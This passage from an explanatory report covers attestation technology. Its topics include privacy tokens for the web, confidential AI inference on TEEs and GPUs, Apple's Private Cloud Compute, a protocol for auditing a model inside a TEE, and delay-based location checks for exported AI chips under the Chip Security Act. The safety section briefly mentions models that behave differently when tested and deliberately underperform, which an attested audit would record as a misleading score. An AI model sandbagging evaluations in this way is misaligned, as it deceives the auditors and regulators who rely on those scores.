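*PACT the open web doesn't need another trust oligopoly* (ai.rud.is, 2026), a detailed criticism published the day after the announcement, accepts that the cryptography is mostly sound but objects that nobody had settled who could issue tokens. It also predicts a "ratchet". At first a token would only save its holder a CAPTCHA. As more people got tokens, visitors without one would look more suspicious and sites would challenge them a little more often, until most sites turned them away, even though nobody had decided to make tokens compulsory. Tor users, people with unusual browsers, archives and researchers who scan the internet would suffer.

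The July specification partly answers the question about issuers, because anyone can become an Anchor if a Moderator will accept them. It doesn't include the accreditation process or the right of appeal that ai.rud.is called for. Its small safeguard against the ratchet resembles WEI's holdback. When a site asks for a Credential but doesn't require one, browsers should sometimes decline at random, so that sites keep serving people who have none. Schlesinger and colleagues don't set a rate, and the safeguard has no effect on a site that already requires Credentials.

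PACT mainly protects people without Endorsements by letting them earn a Credential in the ways they use now, such as solving a CAPTCHA or creating an account. Mozilla says the system would then be no worse for them than today's web, but also says that bots now beat people at CAPTCHAs. If a Moderator accepts solved CAPTCHAs, bots can get Credentials by solving them, and if it stops accepting them, people without Endorsements have to log in or leave. Google faces the same choice over the puzzles it offers beside its QR code.

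The critic at ai.rud.is also expects people to farm tokens and sell them. Anchors can limit how many Endorsements each user gets, but they have to tie the limit to something stable, and the critic thinks this will lead them back to attested hardware. They may not need it, because a VPN company can set a limit per subscription and a phone company can set one per phone number. Whether those limits are enough depends on how easily attackers can buy or steal accounts.

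If those accounts prove easy to obtain, Moderators will want stronger Anchors, and PACT lets an Anchor use any test it chooses. Apple could be an Anchor and endorse only genuine Apple devices. The second method in the protocol draft lets people use digital identity documents they already hold, which would raise VanderSloot's worry about government ID again. As long as a Moderator also accepts other Anchors, it can't single out visitors who lack an approved device or a document. A Moderator that accepted only device makers would exclude visitors without an approved device, as Apple's tokens do.

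## Attested AI inference

In the disputes over browsers and phones, companies wanted proof about their users' machines, whereas with AI services the user is usually the one who needs proof. Inference, which means running a trained model to answer queries, mostly happens in data centres that the user can't see. A customer may want evidence that the operator can't read the query, and an auditor or regulator may want evidence of which model answered it.

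Encryption protects queries crossing the network and data stored on disk. But Kerner (2026) explains in *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference* that a query normally sits unprotected in memory while the model processes it, and anyone with privileged access to the machine can read it there. Business customers had been worrying about this. Kerner cites reports that NVIDIA, Palantir and Booz Allen Hamilton restricted their use of Anthropic's models after a change in its data retention policy. OpenAI could not rule out that a mathematician's private research had helped its model solve part of the Navier-Stokes problem.

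### Confidential computing on NVIDIA's chips

Large models run on graphics processors (GPUs), and most earlier trusted execution environments (TEEs) protected only the main processor. NVIDIA's H100 and B200 GPUs have a confidential mode, but Intel (2026) warns that a GPU is not a complete TEE on its own. It depends on a confidential virtual machine, a TEE on the main processor that can hold a whole operating system. This virtual machine sends the GPU its data and manages its work, so a customer needs evidence about both chips.

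On a server with an Intel processor, the joint attestation works as follows.

1. The processor starts the virtual machine and measures its software.
2. The virtual machine and the GPU exchange keys and open an encrypted channel. The server's own operating system lies outside that channel and can't read what passes through it.
3. A program in the virtual machine collects a signed quote from the processor and a signed report from the GPU, each with a nonce.
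4. Intel's verification service, Trust Authority, checks the processor's quote and forwards the GPU's report to NVIDIA's Remote Attestation Service.
5. NVIDIA's service checks the signature and certificates, compares the measurements with the values it expects, and returns a signed verdict.
6. Intel places NVIDIA's verdict inside a token that it signs itself. The customer checks the token before releasing any data.

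One attestation request can cover up to eight GPUs. Intel's sample token lists each GPU's type, its driver and firmware versions, whether debugging is off and whether the nonce matched. It has no field for the AI model. The GPU's evidence shows that a genuine chip is running NVIDIA's approved software, but that chip could be running any model.

The model's identity has to come from the virtual machine. The measured software can hash the model's weights (the numbers that training produced) as it loads them and include that hash in an attestation. Another way is to encrypt the model and give the key only to a machine that has passed the checks. NVIDIA's *Appendix A. Validated Configuration Profile Template* follows the second approach, with a signed software image, encrypted model files and no way for an administrator to log in.

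### Checking a GPU without NVIDIA

NVIDIA offers three ways to verify a GPU, and all of them depend on NVIDIA to some extent. NVIDIA's *Attestation using NRAS (Most Secure)* describes the first, in which the company's cloud service does the whole check. Its *Attestation using Local Verifier* describes the second, in which the customer's own computer compares the measurements. That computer still has to get the expected values from NVIDIA, along with confirmation that no certificate has been revoked. The third, Trust Outpost, keeps copies of that information on the customer's premises, so it suits sites with no internet connection. Customers need an agreement with NVIDIA to get Trust Outpost, according to the company's *Customer-Managed Attestation*.

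A customer can therefore avoid contacting NVIDIA during a check, but NVIDIA still certifies the GPUs and signs the list of good measurements. When a check does rely on NVIDIA's service, an outage stops Intel from issuing a token for the combined evidence, and a long delay can cause the nonce to expire. NVIDIA also collects IP addresses and the unique identity of each GPU it checks. This is less intrusive for a GPU in a data centre than for somebody's phone, but it gives NVIDIA a record of where customers are using its confidential chips.

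The customer's own software can decide whether to send data to an attested machine. sol pbc, a small company with a journal app, rents confidential machines from Microsoft to run a model for people whose computers are too old to run it. *confidential processing* (jer and extro, 2026) describes how the app on the user's computer checks AMD's signature on the processor's report, a fresh statement of what the machine loaded at start-up, and the GPU's evidence. The app also refuses processor firmware below a minimum version. If any check fails, it sends nothing. The expected values are part of the app's open-source code, so the company can't change what the app accepts without publishing a new release.

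### Public logs of software

All of these checks end by comparing hashes, and even specialists can find it hard to learn what a given hash covers. One developer traced NVIDIA's procedure step by step and still had to post the question *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?* on the company's forum.

The Trusted Computing Group considers a case in which a government forces a cloud company to install a compromised build. An unexplained hash doesn't protect customers then, because the company can add the compromised build's hash to its list of approved values, and the customer's check will succeed. A public log helps only if customers' software refuses any build that isn't in the log. The company must then either list the compromised build in the log or fail the check.

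This only works if the company can't quietly remove the entry afterwards. Logs of this kind usually combine their entries into a tree of hashes. Suppose a log holds four releases with hashes a, b, c and d. The log's operator publishes a single value, the root:

root = H(H(a ‖ b) ‖ H(c ‖ d))

To show that release c is in the log, the operator supplies d and H(a ‖ b). The customer's software computes H(c ‖ d), joins it to H(a ‖ b), hashes the result and compares it with the root. Each proof for a log of a million releases would need only 20 such values.

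When a fifth release, e, arrives, the new root is H(old root ‖ e). Anyone who kept the old root can confirm that the new one was computed from it. If the operator had deleted or changed c, the log's earlier entries would no longer produce the old root, and the operator could not feasibly find other entries that did. The operator could still show a targeted customer a different log from the one everybody else sees, but customers or independent monitors can detect this by comparing the roots they receive.

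A log is useful only if people inspect what it records. The Trusted Computing Group thinks it is impossible to audit every piece of software. It suggests that a supplier either pay for one careful audit that all its customers can use or publish its programs so that anyone can examine them.

### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Apple built a public log into a consumer service in 2024. Its phones and computers answer simpler AI requests themselves and send harder ones to Private Cloud Compute, a set of servers with Apple's own chips. Under the design Apple published that year, the user's device does the following before sending a request:

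1. It obtains attestations from the servers that might handle the request. Each contains a server's public key and measurements of its software.
2. It checks that the certificates lead back to Apple and that the measurements match a release in the public log.
3. It encrypts the request so that only servers that passed can read it. If none passed, it doesn't send the request.

Apple's servers are supposed to delete each request after answering it, and Apple left out the remote login tools that administrators normally use. To let outside researchers look for mistakes, Apple promised to publish the software image of every release within 90 days of logging it, and provided a tool for testing the server software on a Mac. It also published the source code of some security components, but not of the whole system.

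A researcher can study the software that Apple says its servers run, and the user's device can check that a server attests to the same software. That check depends on the server's hardware, which outsiders can't inspect in Apple's data centres. Apple makes the chips, certifies their keys, runs the servers and writes the software on the phone that checks them. The Trusted Computing Group notes that collusion is less likely when the chip's maker and the cloud operator are different companies, but Apple is both. Apple has commissioned an independent auditor to examine its controls over the service's provisioning system. The audit can cover internal procedures that wouldn't appear in any log, but the public has to trust the auditor's findings.

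### Auditing a model that the auditor can't see

Private Cloud Compute mainly protects the user's data. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to also prove that a model obtained a particular score on a particular safety test. A company usually won't give outsiders its model's weights, and an auditor doesn't want to reveal the test questions because the company could then train its model to pass. Under the proposal, the company sends the weights and the auditor sends the questions to a TEE that neither controls.

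At the start of each of the protocol's three steps, the TEE loads a publicly known software image, generates a new key pair, and attests to the image and the public key together. Anyone with a secret to contribute then checks this attestation and encrypts the secret with the public key.

1. **Preparation.** This step is optional. The company sends its model, and the TEE makes a smaller version by quantizing it, which means storing the weights with less precision. The TEE signs the hashes of both versions to show that one came from the other, and returns the smaller version in encrypted form.
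2. **Audit.** The company sends the model and the auditor sends the test. The TEE runs the test in a sandbox, so that malicious code in the model or the test can't alter the measurements. It publishes a single overall score in a public log, along with an attestation of the model and the test, and then shuts down.
3. **Use.** A new TEE downloads the audit's attestations. The company loads its model, and the TEE stops if the model's hash doesn't match. A user then sends an encrypted prompt and receives an answer with an attestation that connects the model, the score, the prompt and the answer.

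| Party | What it keeps secret | Who else may see it |
|---|---|---|
| AI company | The model's weights | Nobody |
| Auditor | The test's code and questions | The regulator |
| User | The prompt and the answer | Anyone the user chooses to show |

The public can see the TEE's software, the hashes and the score. A user who gets a dangerous answer can show the last attestation to a regulator as proof that the audited model produced it. Schnabl and colleagues suggest that the operator of a self-driving car could similarly use an attestation in court after an accident to show that the model driving at the time had been audited.

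The published pseudocode for the audit step signs the hashes of the model and the test but mistakenly omits the score, which the attestation covers according to the accompanying text. Anyone building the system would have to add the score to the signed data. Otherwise, a company could attach a better score to a genuine attestation.

### What the prototype cost

The team built a prototype on Nitro Enclaves, Amazon's TEE technology, using the 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.1. The enclaves had no GPU and little memory, so the team ran the model on CPUs and quantized its weights to 4 bits. They sent it 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks: multiple-choice questions from MMLU, news articles to summarise from XSum, and user messages from ToxicChat, some of which try to provoke toxic replies. For comparison, they also ran the quantized model without an enclave on two rented machines,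 and the 16-bit model on a GPU.

| | Enclave, 4 cores | No enclave, 4 cores | No enclave, 8 cores | GPU, 16-bit model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price per hour | $0.38 | $0.19 | $0.38 | $0.89 |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 3.54 | 202 |
| Price per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $3.01 | $0.12 |
| MMLU accuracy | 51.4% | 52.6% | 48.6% | 58.9% |
| Summary similarity score | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.58 |
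| Toxic replies | 2.4% | 2.0% | 1.7% | 2.6% |

The enclave slowed the model by only about 10%. It cost 2.2 times as much as the plain four-core machine, mainly because the team had to rent a machine twice the size, part of which stayed outside the enclave. Running without a GPU added far more time and cost. By the paper's own prices, 100,000 tokens (pieces of text about four characters long in these tests) cost $5.80 in the enclave and $0.12 on the GPU, a ratio of about 48. The paper gives the ratio as 21.7, which matches the plain four-core machine instead. At these speeds, a test that needed a million tokens of output would take more than six days and cost $58 in the enclave, compared with about 83 minutes and $1.20 on the GPU.

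Schnabl and colleagues expect a version with confidential GPUs to cut the overhead to perhaps five times. They wrote that these GPUs could not yet work together under this protection, which would have ruled out the largest models. Intel's service now verifies groups of eight, which at least reduces that obstacle, but nobody has published the same experiment on such groups.

The scores also raise a problem with the preparation step. Schnabl and colleagues propose that a company could audit the smaller, quantized version of its model and deploy the full one, with the signed hashes as evidence that the audit is "a valid approximation". In their own tests, the full model scored 58.9% on MMLU and the quantized one 51.4%. Some of that gap comes from other settings, and random sampling made the quantized model's three runs differ by as much as four points. But the hashes prove only that one model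 came from the other, not that the two behave alike, and even a small difference might matter in a safety test. A regulator would do better to require an audit of the version that customers use.

The team acknowledges several other limits. Everyone has to trust the maker of the TEE, which in the prototype is Amazon, who also owns the servers. Running an audit on several makers' hardware would let people choose which attestation to believe. This would give better assurance about the score, but a flaw in any one maker's hardware could leak the weights and the test. Users might still copy some of a model's abilities by asking it enough questions. The published protocol also omits the protections against replayed messages that a real system would need.

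### Which services offer it

*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) assessed twenty ways to govern AI at the point of use and checked four large providers' documentation, as of 22 May 2026, to see which ones they offered. None of the four let customers verify, through its ordinary AI service, that a model's answer came from a TEE. Google and Amazon rented out TEEs on which customers could run their own software, but didn't extend this to answers from Gemini or Amazon's Bedrock service. Anthropic and OpenAI documented no confidential inference. Ansari concluded that the providers' product decisions were holding back confidential inference, since the technology for it already existed.

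He found that no provider had certificates tying each answer to its prompt and model, as in the third step of *Attestable Audits*, and he judged that they still needed research. Anthropic and Google do sign some of their models' intermediate reasoning. Those signatures let the company recognise its own model's text when a customer sends it back, but they carry no evidence from the hardware. No provider cryptographically signed the results of safety or capability tests either.

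Several companies have announced something since.

| Provider | What it has announced | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Cohere | Attested inference on machines dedicated to one customer | Available since 16 September 2026 |
| OpenAI | Private Inference, in attested environments | Alpha test with a few customers since 25 November 2026 |
| sol pbc | Attested inference for its journal app | A paid option, still under development in November 2026 |
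| Google | The TPU 8tx, an AI chip system with confidential computing | Announced on 9 November 2026 |

Cohere charges nothing extra for the protection. Its serving director told Kerner that every answer comes with an attestation report, but Kerner found it unclear whether the system is checked for each request or only when it starts. Cohere has registered its approved measurements with Intel and plans to publish the software that runs its models. Until then, customers can confirm that the software is the approved version but cannot read it.

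According to Faisal's *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference* (2026), OpenAI presented its plans for private inference on 29 September and has not announced a price. Anthropic took a different approach that month, keeping customers' data in their own cloud accounts under their own keys, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI测试“私密推理* (2026). This gives customers control over stored data, but no evidence of what software handles a query or which model answers it.

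Google's new system pairs its own AI chips with AMD processors, which check each chip's identity and settings before giving it access to protected memory. Google therefore relies on another company for part of the hardware chain, whereas Apple supplied the whole chain in its 2024 design. TechRadar's *Google turned to AMD Epyc, not its own Axion chips* reported that important security details were still unpublished, and that Google's documentation still said its AI chips could not be attached to confidential virtual machines.

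### Safety, and the traffic that nobody attests

With a certificate on every answer, a customer would know which model replied but not whether it was safe. *Attestable Audits* adds a test score, which is useful if the test is good, but 500 messages from ToxicChat can't establish how a model behaves in millions of conversations. Some models also behave differently when tested. Schnabl and colleagues mention models that deliberately underperform, and a TEE would accurately record the misleading score. The hash wouldn't reveal the change in behavior, because the weights would be the same during the test and afterwards.

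The hash of the weights also leaves out much of what shapes an answer. Providers usually add hidden instructions to a user's prompt and may connect the model to a search engine or other tools. An attestation covers these only if the software inside the TEE measures them, and it can't cover a tool that runs outside the TEE.

If a provider can't read its customers' prompts, its staff can't search them for signs that someone is planning a crime. OpenAI pairs its private service with automated safety checks that, 凤凰网 reports, let staff complete a review without seeing the content. Customers would want to know what those checks send out of the protected area, which is another reason to make the software public. Messaging apps have a more basic difficulty, because their users expect only the participants to read a conversation. Portnoy and Klosowski (2026), in *Secure Messaging and AI Remain In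 Conflict Despite the Promise of TEEs*, maintain that TEEs don't remove the conflict between AI and that expectation.

Attestation also doesn't cover what the provider does outside the attested system. Suppose a company has 1,000 servers and runs the audited model in TEEs on 100 of them. Customers served by those 100 get valid evidence, but the other 900 could be running an altered, unaudited model, and no attestation from the first 100 would reveal it. A bank can avoid this problem by having its software send data only to the attested service. A regulator, however, could not use those attestations to confirm that everyone is getting the audited model.

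Ansari considered twelve combinations of who might try to cheat and how capable they were. He rated attested inference adequate against two, partly effective against six, inadequate against one, and not applicable to the other three. None of his twenty mechanisms was adequate against a provider with the resources of a state. To catch a provider that sends some of its traffic elsewhere, a regulator would need to know how many chips the provider has and what all of them are doing.

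## Chips that report where they are

Before a regulator can learn what all of a company's chips are doing, it has to know where they are. The United States has this problem with the chips it lets companies export. Since October 2022 it has restricted sales of the most powerful AI chips to China, but a licence to ship chips to Malaysia or Singapore doesn't physically stop anyone from sending them on to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that enforces export controls, has so few resources that cracking down on smuggling has proved "almost impossible", according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*.

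Supporters of location verification want each exported chip to supply signed evidence of roughly where it is. A chip owned by a company in one country would report, directly or indirectly, to the government of another. This has made attestation an issue between states, and China is among those objecting.

### Timing a signed reply

Satellite positioning is poorly suited to locating chips because the signals barely reach the inside of a data centre and a dishonest operator can fake them. The usual proposal is to measure network delay instead.

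1. A server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a nonce and starts a timer.
2. The chip signs the nonce with a private key that its manufacturer has certified, and returns the signature.
3. The landmark stops the timer and checks the signature.
4. The landmark calculates the greatest distance the messages could have covered in that time:

distance ≤ speed × time ÷ 2

Light travels through optical fibre at about 200,000 km per second. If a landmark sends a chip a nonce and receives the reply 10 milliseconds later, the messages covered at most 2,000 km there and back, so the chip is within 1,000 km of the landmark. The chip can't prepare its answer before the nonce arrives, because the answer depends on the nonce. *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026) reports that developers have demonstrated this kind of check on NVIDIA's H100.

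Suppose a landmark in Singapore accepts only replies that arrive within 10 milliseconds. The distances in the table are approximate.

| Where the chip is | Distance from Singapore | Fastest possible reply through fibre | Can it pass? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kuala Lumpur | 310 km | 3.1 ms | Yes |
| Jakarta | 900 km | 9 ms | Yes |
| Bangkok | 1,400 km | 14 ms | No |
| Shenzhen | 2,600 km | 26 ms | No |

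A chip that passes the test is not in China, but the test doesn't show whether it is in Kuala Lumpur or Jakarta. Signals travel faster through air than through ordinary fibre, at nearly 300,000 km per second. A cautious verifier would assume that speed and conclude only that the chip is within 1,500 km of the landmark. Even at that speed, a reply from Shenzhen would take at least 17 milliseconds.

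Replies on real networks take longer than the times in the table because cables don't run in straight lines, routers hold messages in queues, and the chip needs time to sign. Each extra millisecond adds 100 km to the possible distance. If a chip in Kuala Lumpur takes 30 milliseconds to reply, it could be anywhere within 3,000 km of the landmark, which includes Shenzhen, and its honest owner can't prove that it hasn't moved. But delay can only make a chip look farther away than it is, so the landmark can send many requests and keep the fastest reply.

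Timing the response also defeats the simplest relay. Under Google's browser proposal, bots could forward their requests to one genuine phone because nobody timed the answer. A smuggler could similarly put an ordinary computer next to the landmark and have it forward the nonce to a chip in Shenzhen, but the signature would have to travel back from Shenzhen and would arrive too late to have come from a chip nearby. The relay works only if the smuggler has extracted the chip's key and can sign near the landmark.

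How precisely the method can locate a chip depends on the number and position of the landmarks. If a second landmark in Bangkok also gets a reply within 10 milliseconds, the chip must be in the area where the two circles overlap, which is mostly the Malay Peninsula and the surrounding sea. The method needs much more precision close to a border. Hanoi is roughly 130 km from China, so even a landmark inside a Hanoi data centre would need a reply within about 1.3 milliseconds to rule China out, and the chip might need most of that time to sign. Somebody also has to guard the landmarks, because if an operator secretly moved one, the distances calculated from it would be wrong.

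A smuggler can evade the location check by preventing the chip from responding. Investigators then won't know where the chip went, but they will know which buyer to question. Chips also stop responding when they break or when their owners disconnect them for repairs, so the check is useful only if someone investigates missing responses and can tell which ones have legitimate causes.

Even a truthful location doesn't reveal who is using the chip, so location checks would not detect the kind of remote use that Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, raised at a hearing on 3 December 2026. He cited reports that Chinese developers were remotely using advanced American chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

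### The evidence of smuggling

In May 2025 NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told reporters there was "no evidence" that smugglers were taking its AI chips to China, as The Wire China's *To Track or Not to Track* recounts. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who used to design chips, told Reuters that year that credible reports, some unpublished, described large-scale smuggling.

In March 2026 the US Justice Department charged three people with illegally transferring American servers and AI technology worth $2.5 billion to China, according to an NBC report relayed by the Russian state outlet Sputnik in *美媒：美国多家网络安全公司支持一项旨在防止人工智能芯片走私到中国和其他国家的法案* (2026). Huang then changed his position at the December hearing. "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it," he told Scott, as quoted in Mollman's *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*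 (2026). He maintained that NVIDIA had complied with export controls. NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) describes his testimony as the first time he had acknowledged smuggling to China.

Hardly anyone now disputes that chip smuggling happens, but its scale is much less certain. Huang's testimony doesn't show that location checks would have caught the smuggling.

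### The Chip Security Act

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act on 8 May 2025, and Foster and the Republican Bill Huizenga sponsored a House version a week later. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a rewritten bill in March 2026. The vote was 42 to 0, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act* (2025). In June, Huizenga offered a version as an amendment to the annual defence bill. The table compares the U.S. Senate's *Chip Security Act* (2025) with the U.S. House's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026).

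| | Senate bill, May 2025 | House amendment, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Main requirement | Exported chips must have a mechanism that verifies their location | Exported chips must have a mechanism that can verify whether someone has illegally diverted them |
| Deadline after enactment | 180 days | One year |
| Accepted methods | Any feasible technique for verifying location | On-site audits, a trusted company's attestations, pings to a landmark server, or another method Commerce approves |
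| Reports of trouble | Licence holders must report credible signs of diversion or tampering | Commerce may require a report when a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip is where it should be |
| Waiver | None | Commerce may waive the rules if they unduly burden US competitiveness and other conditions hold |

Neither version requires delay-based checks or any other signed evidence from the chip. An "attestation" in the June text is a company's statement that it still has all its chips, and it may involve no cryptography. Commerce could also rely on audits alone. Rehman (2026), a blogger who disclaims any legal expertise, objects in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the text calls for "periodic" audits rather than random ones. An operator who knew the date could prepare for the inspectors. A delay check can run every day, so it would leave operators much less time to prepare.

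Both versions let Commerce keep a record of each chip's location and current user. The June text applies only to products for data centres and exempts chips inside the United States. It also lets Commerce allow extra time to repair a mechanism before anyone has to report that it failed, which would spare some honest operators whose chips stop responding.

Congress had not passed the Act by 5 December 2026, but it had a good chance of doing so soon. In November, Congress was considering it and two other chip bills for the defence package, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). On the day of Huang's testimony, Scott signalled his support for a group of chip export bills. Politico called this "a significant endorsement", as quoted in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*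 (2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reported on 4 December that his was the last approval needed to attach three of the bills to the package, and that negotiators expected to release the text within days. Another of the bills, the AI Overwatch Act, would ban sales to China of chips as powerful as NVIDIA's Blackwell generation for at least 18 months. The final text may differ from Huizenga's.

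The Commerce Department has issued rules on remote access to chips, the problem that location checks can't solve. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that the rules particularly affect companies in Malaysia and Singapore. NVIDIA has said it is applying them worldwide.

### What NVIDIA has built

NVIDIA moved from offering a monitoring service to requiring one in about a year. In December 2025 it announced optional software that data centre operators could use to monitor their GPUs. Reuters had reported that the company had privately demonstrated a location feature. Tom's Hardware noted that NVIDIA didn't deny this but hadn't formally confirmed that the software could locate a GPU.

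NVIDIA now calls the service Fleet Intelligence. The operator installs a program, called an agent, on each server. The agent collects data on power, temperature, use, errors and network connections, and sends it to a cloud service that NVIDIA runs. Operators see the results on a dashboard and can download reports. NVIDIA has published the agent's source code so that operators can check what it collects, and says the agent can't change a machine's settings.

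Fleet Intelligence also checks the firmware of each Blackwell and Vera Rubin GPU daily, or on request, through the same NVIDIA attestation service that customers use for confidential computing. It monitors GPUs of the older Hopper generation, which includes the H100, but does not attest them. An operator who tampered with the agent on a Hopper server might therefore be able to send false data, because Fleet Intelligence would have no signature from the GPU to check it against.

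A signature on firmware measurements proves which chip signed them, but not where the chip is. NVIDIA's technical description explains that operators can group their machines by site, but not how the service would detect that a machine had left its site. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the service uses communication delays and other data from the servers to locate GPUs. To resist a dishonest operator, the service would have to time a reply signed by the GPU. If it timed only the messages of the software agent on the server, the operator could run a copy of the agent near the landmark server used to measure the delay, while the GPU was elsewhere.

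On 30 November 2026, NVIDIA announced that it would require "neoclouds" (newer cloud companies that mostly rent out GPUs) outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence. It had already made monitoring a condition of official partner status for cloud companies in Southeast Asia, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. The announcement gave no start date, and ifeng's *英伟达出手！强制海外客户部署GPU定位工具* (2026) found it unclear whether the rule covers equipment that customers already own.

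NVIDIA describes the tool as a way for customers to verify their chips' identity and location for audits by the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). By this description, the customer gives the evidence to BIS, but NVIDIA receives the underlying data first. NVIDIA therefore learns which machines a foreign customer has and how busy they are. A service that collected less data would be easy to design, because checking location by network delay requires only a chip's identity, a signature and a time.

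Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 GPUs. A single leading developer might use about that many to train one model, judging by the figure in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025). NVIDIA also still sends people to check that its products remain at customers' sites.

The requirement weakens one of the industry's main arguments against the Chip Security Act. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, called the bill's tracking rules "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Foster says NVIDIA's representatives told him privately that the company could do it, though they put nothing in writing and NVIDIA didn't respond to questions about his account. CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, points to working prototypes on the H100. It complains that trade associations want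 proof at a global scale before the law takes effect, which nobody could provide without first deploying the technology.

The trade associations still have a reasonable point about reliability. Even if a prototype shows that a chip can answer in time when its operator cooperates, we won't know how often honest operators' chips will fail on poor networks, or how many smugglers will get through.

### Reporting, restricting and disabling

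Much of the international dispute runs together three functions that give outsiders very different amounts of power.

| Function | If a chip is in a forbidden place | What it requires | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting location | Somebody learns that it is missing or can't prove where it is | A signing key, software and landmarks | Fleet Intelligence and the ping option in the Chip Security Act |
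| Restricting use | The chip refuses to work there, or stops when its licence expires | A check that the owner can't remove from the chip | Foster's first plan in 2025 |
| Disabling remotely | Somebody sends a command that stops it | A command that the chip must obey | China's suspicions about the H20, which NVIDIA denies |

Reporting leaves the chip working, so a government that receives a bad report has to act through inspectors, courts or future export licences. The other two functions act on the chip itself, but they are harder to build. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) lists enforcement built into hardware among the least mature of twenty mechanisms for governing AI chips.

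Restriction and remote disablement are less distinct than they appear in the table. If a chip needs a new licence every month, whoever issues the licences can shut it down within a month by not sending one. A chip that only reports its location can't be disabled this way unless somebody changes the chip or its firmware.

China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, raised location tracking and remote shutdown together when it summoned NVIDIA on 31 July 2025. It asked the company to explain "backdoor" risks in the H20, which NVIDIA had designed to comply with US limits on chip sales to China. The regulator cited US lawmakers' calls for tracking in exported chips, and said American AI experts had described NVIDIA's location and remote shutdown technology as mature. Its statement gave no technical evidence that the H20 contained either technology.

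Its suspicion of future chips had a better basis. Foster first planned to stop chips without a proper licence from starting up. Cotton's bill, then before the Senate, required a study of ways to "modify the functionality" of illicitly acquired chips, and required Commerce to mandate any additional mechanisms it judged appropriate. Supporters of chip governance have also linked location reporting to disabling chips. O'Gara and colleagues treat location reporting and "geolocking" as separate options, but one of their arguments for location attestation is that it could help find and deactivate smuggled chips.

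In an August 2025 blog post replying to the accusations, NVIDIA's chief security officer, David Reber, wrote that NVIDIA's chips had no kill switches or backdoors and shouldn't have them, because hackers and hostile governments would eventually find any hidden control. He gave the example of the Clipper chip, a 1990s US government encryption device with built-in access for officials. Researchers found serious weaknesses in it. He also rejected the comparison with phones that people can locate or wipe remotely, because those are software features that the owner controls.

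Reber's argument is strong against remote disablement, because someone who stole the power to issue shutdown commands might be able to stop data centres in many countries at once. It is much weaker against location reporting, because signing a nonce gives nobody control over the chip. NVIDIA's newer GPUs also already sign evidence for customers who want confidential computing. When NVIDIA announced its monitoring software that December, it repeated that its GPUs had no kill switches or hardware tracking. But Reber's distinction between phones and chips depended on the owner having control, and neoclouds outside the United States will no longer be able to decline the software.

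Supporters of the Chip Security Act now emphasise that it is only about reporting. The Foundation for American Innovation denies that the Act calls for GPS tracking, geofencing or kill switches. The June text supports this reading. It states that nothing in the section directs Commerce to require a kill switch, a geofence or physical changes to hardware for checking location. But it also leaves Commerce's other enforcement powers intact and allows "enhanced" mechanisms later. The text doesn't forbid Commerce from requiring remote disablement, so it gives foreign buyers no guarantee against it.

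These assurances haven't satisfied Beijing. It denounced the plan to add the three export measures to the defence bill as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, July 2026).

### Whether buyers have changed suppliers

The evidence that location features reduce American companies' sales is weak. Soon after the H20 summons, Bloomberg reported that Chinese authorities were urging companies to avoid the chip and had asked some of them whether they had found security problems in NVIDIA's hardware. But the authorities also asked why those companies weren't buying Chinese chips, which Beijing wanted to promote anyway. Since nobody had shown that the H20 had a location feature, the episode is at most evidence that suspicion of such a feature can hurt sales.

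Neoclouds outside China would be a better test, because their governments generally have less reason to favour Chinese suppliers. NVIDIA announced its requirement for them on 30 November 2026, so as of 5 December it is too early to tell whether any will leave NVIDIA. Switching to another American chip designer might not help them for long, since the Chip Security Act would cover all exported data centre chips above the relevant performance limits. They would have more freedom than a bank customer whose app accepts only certified phones, but only if a non-American chip could do the same work.

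Location checks might also increase sales. GeoComply, Multibeam and Fortaegis, three companies that develop location technology, told congressional leaders that better verification would speed up export approvals and open new markets. They acknowledged that they would profit from the bill, but O'Gara and colleagues also suggest that a government able to see where chips end up may have less reason to extend export controls to more countries. Huizenga's amendment would have Commerce recommend looser controls for chips that carry the mechanisms, but wouldn't require it to adopt them. The amendment would also require a yearly assessment of how foreign chips compare with American ones, which could lead to a waiver if buyers begin to leave.

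## Attesting training compute

Proof that a chip is in Malaysia doesn't show what it is computing. Governments also want to know this because some AI rules depend on how much computation was used to train a model. The EU's AI Act, for example, presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Developers supply these figures themselves. Ansari reviewed the rules of the EU, the United States and the UK in April 2026 and found that none had an independent technical way to confirm the figures or detect a training run that a developer had not reported.

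A treaty limiting training would need stronger proof than a domestic rule. Each country would suspect the other of cheating, and neither would want to let the other read its developers' code.

### Snapshots, transcripts and inspections

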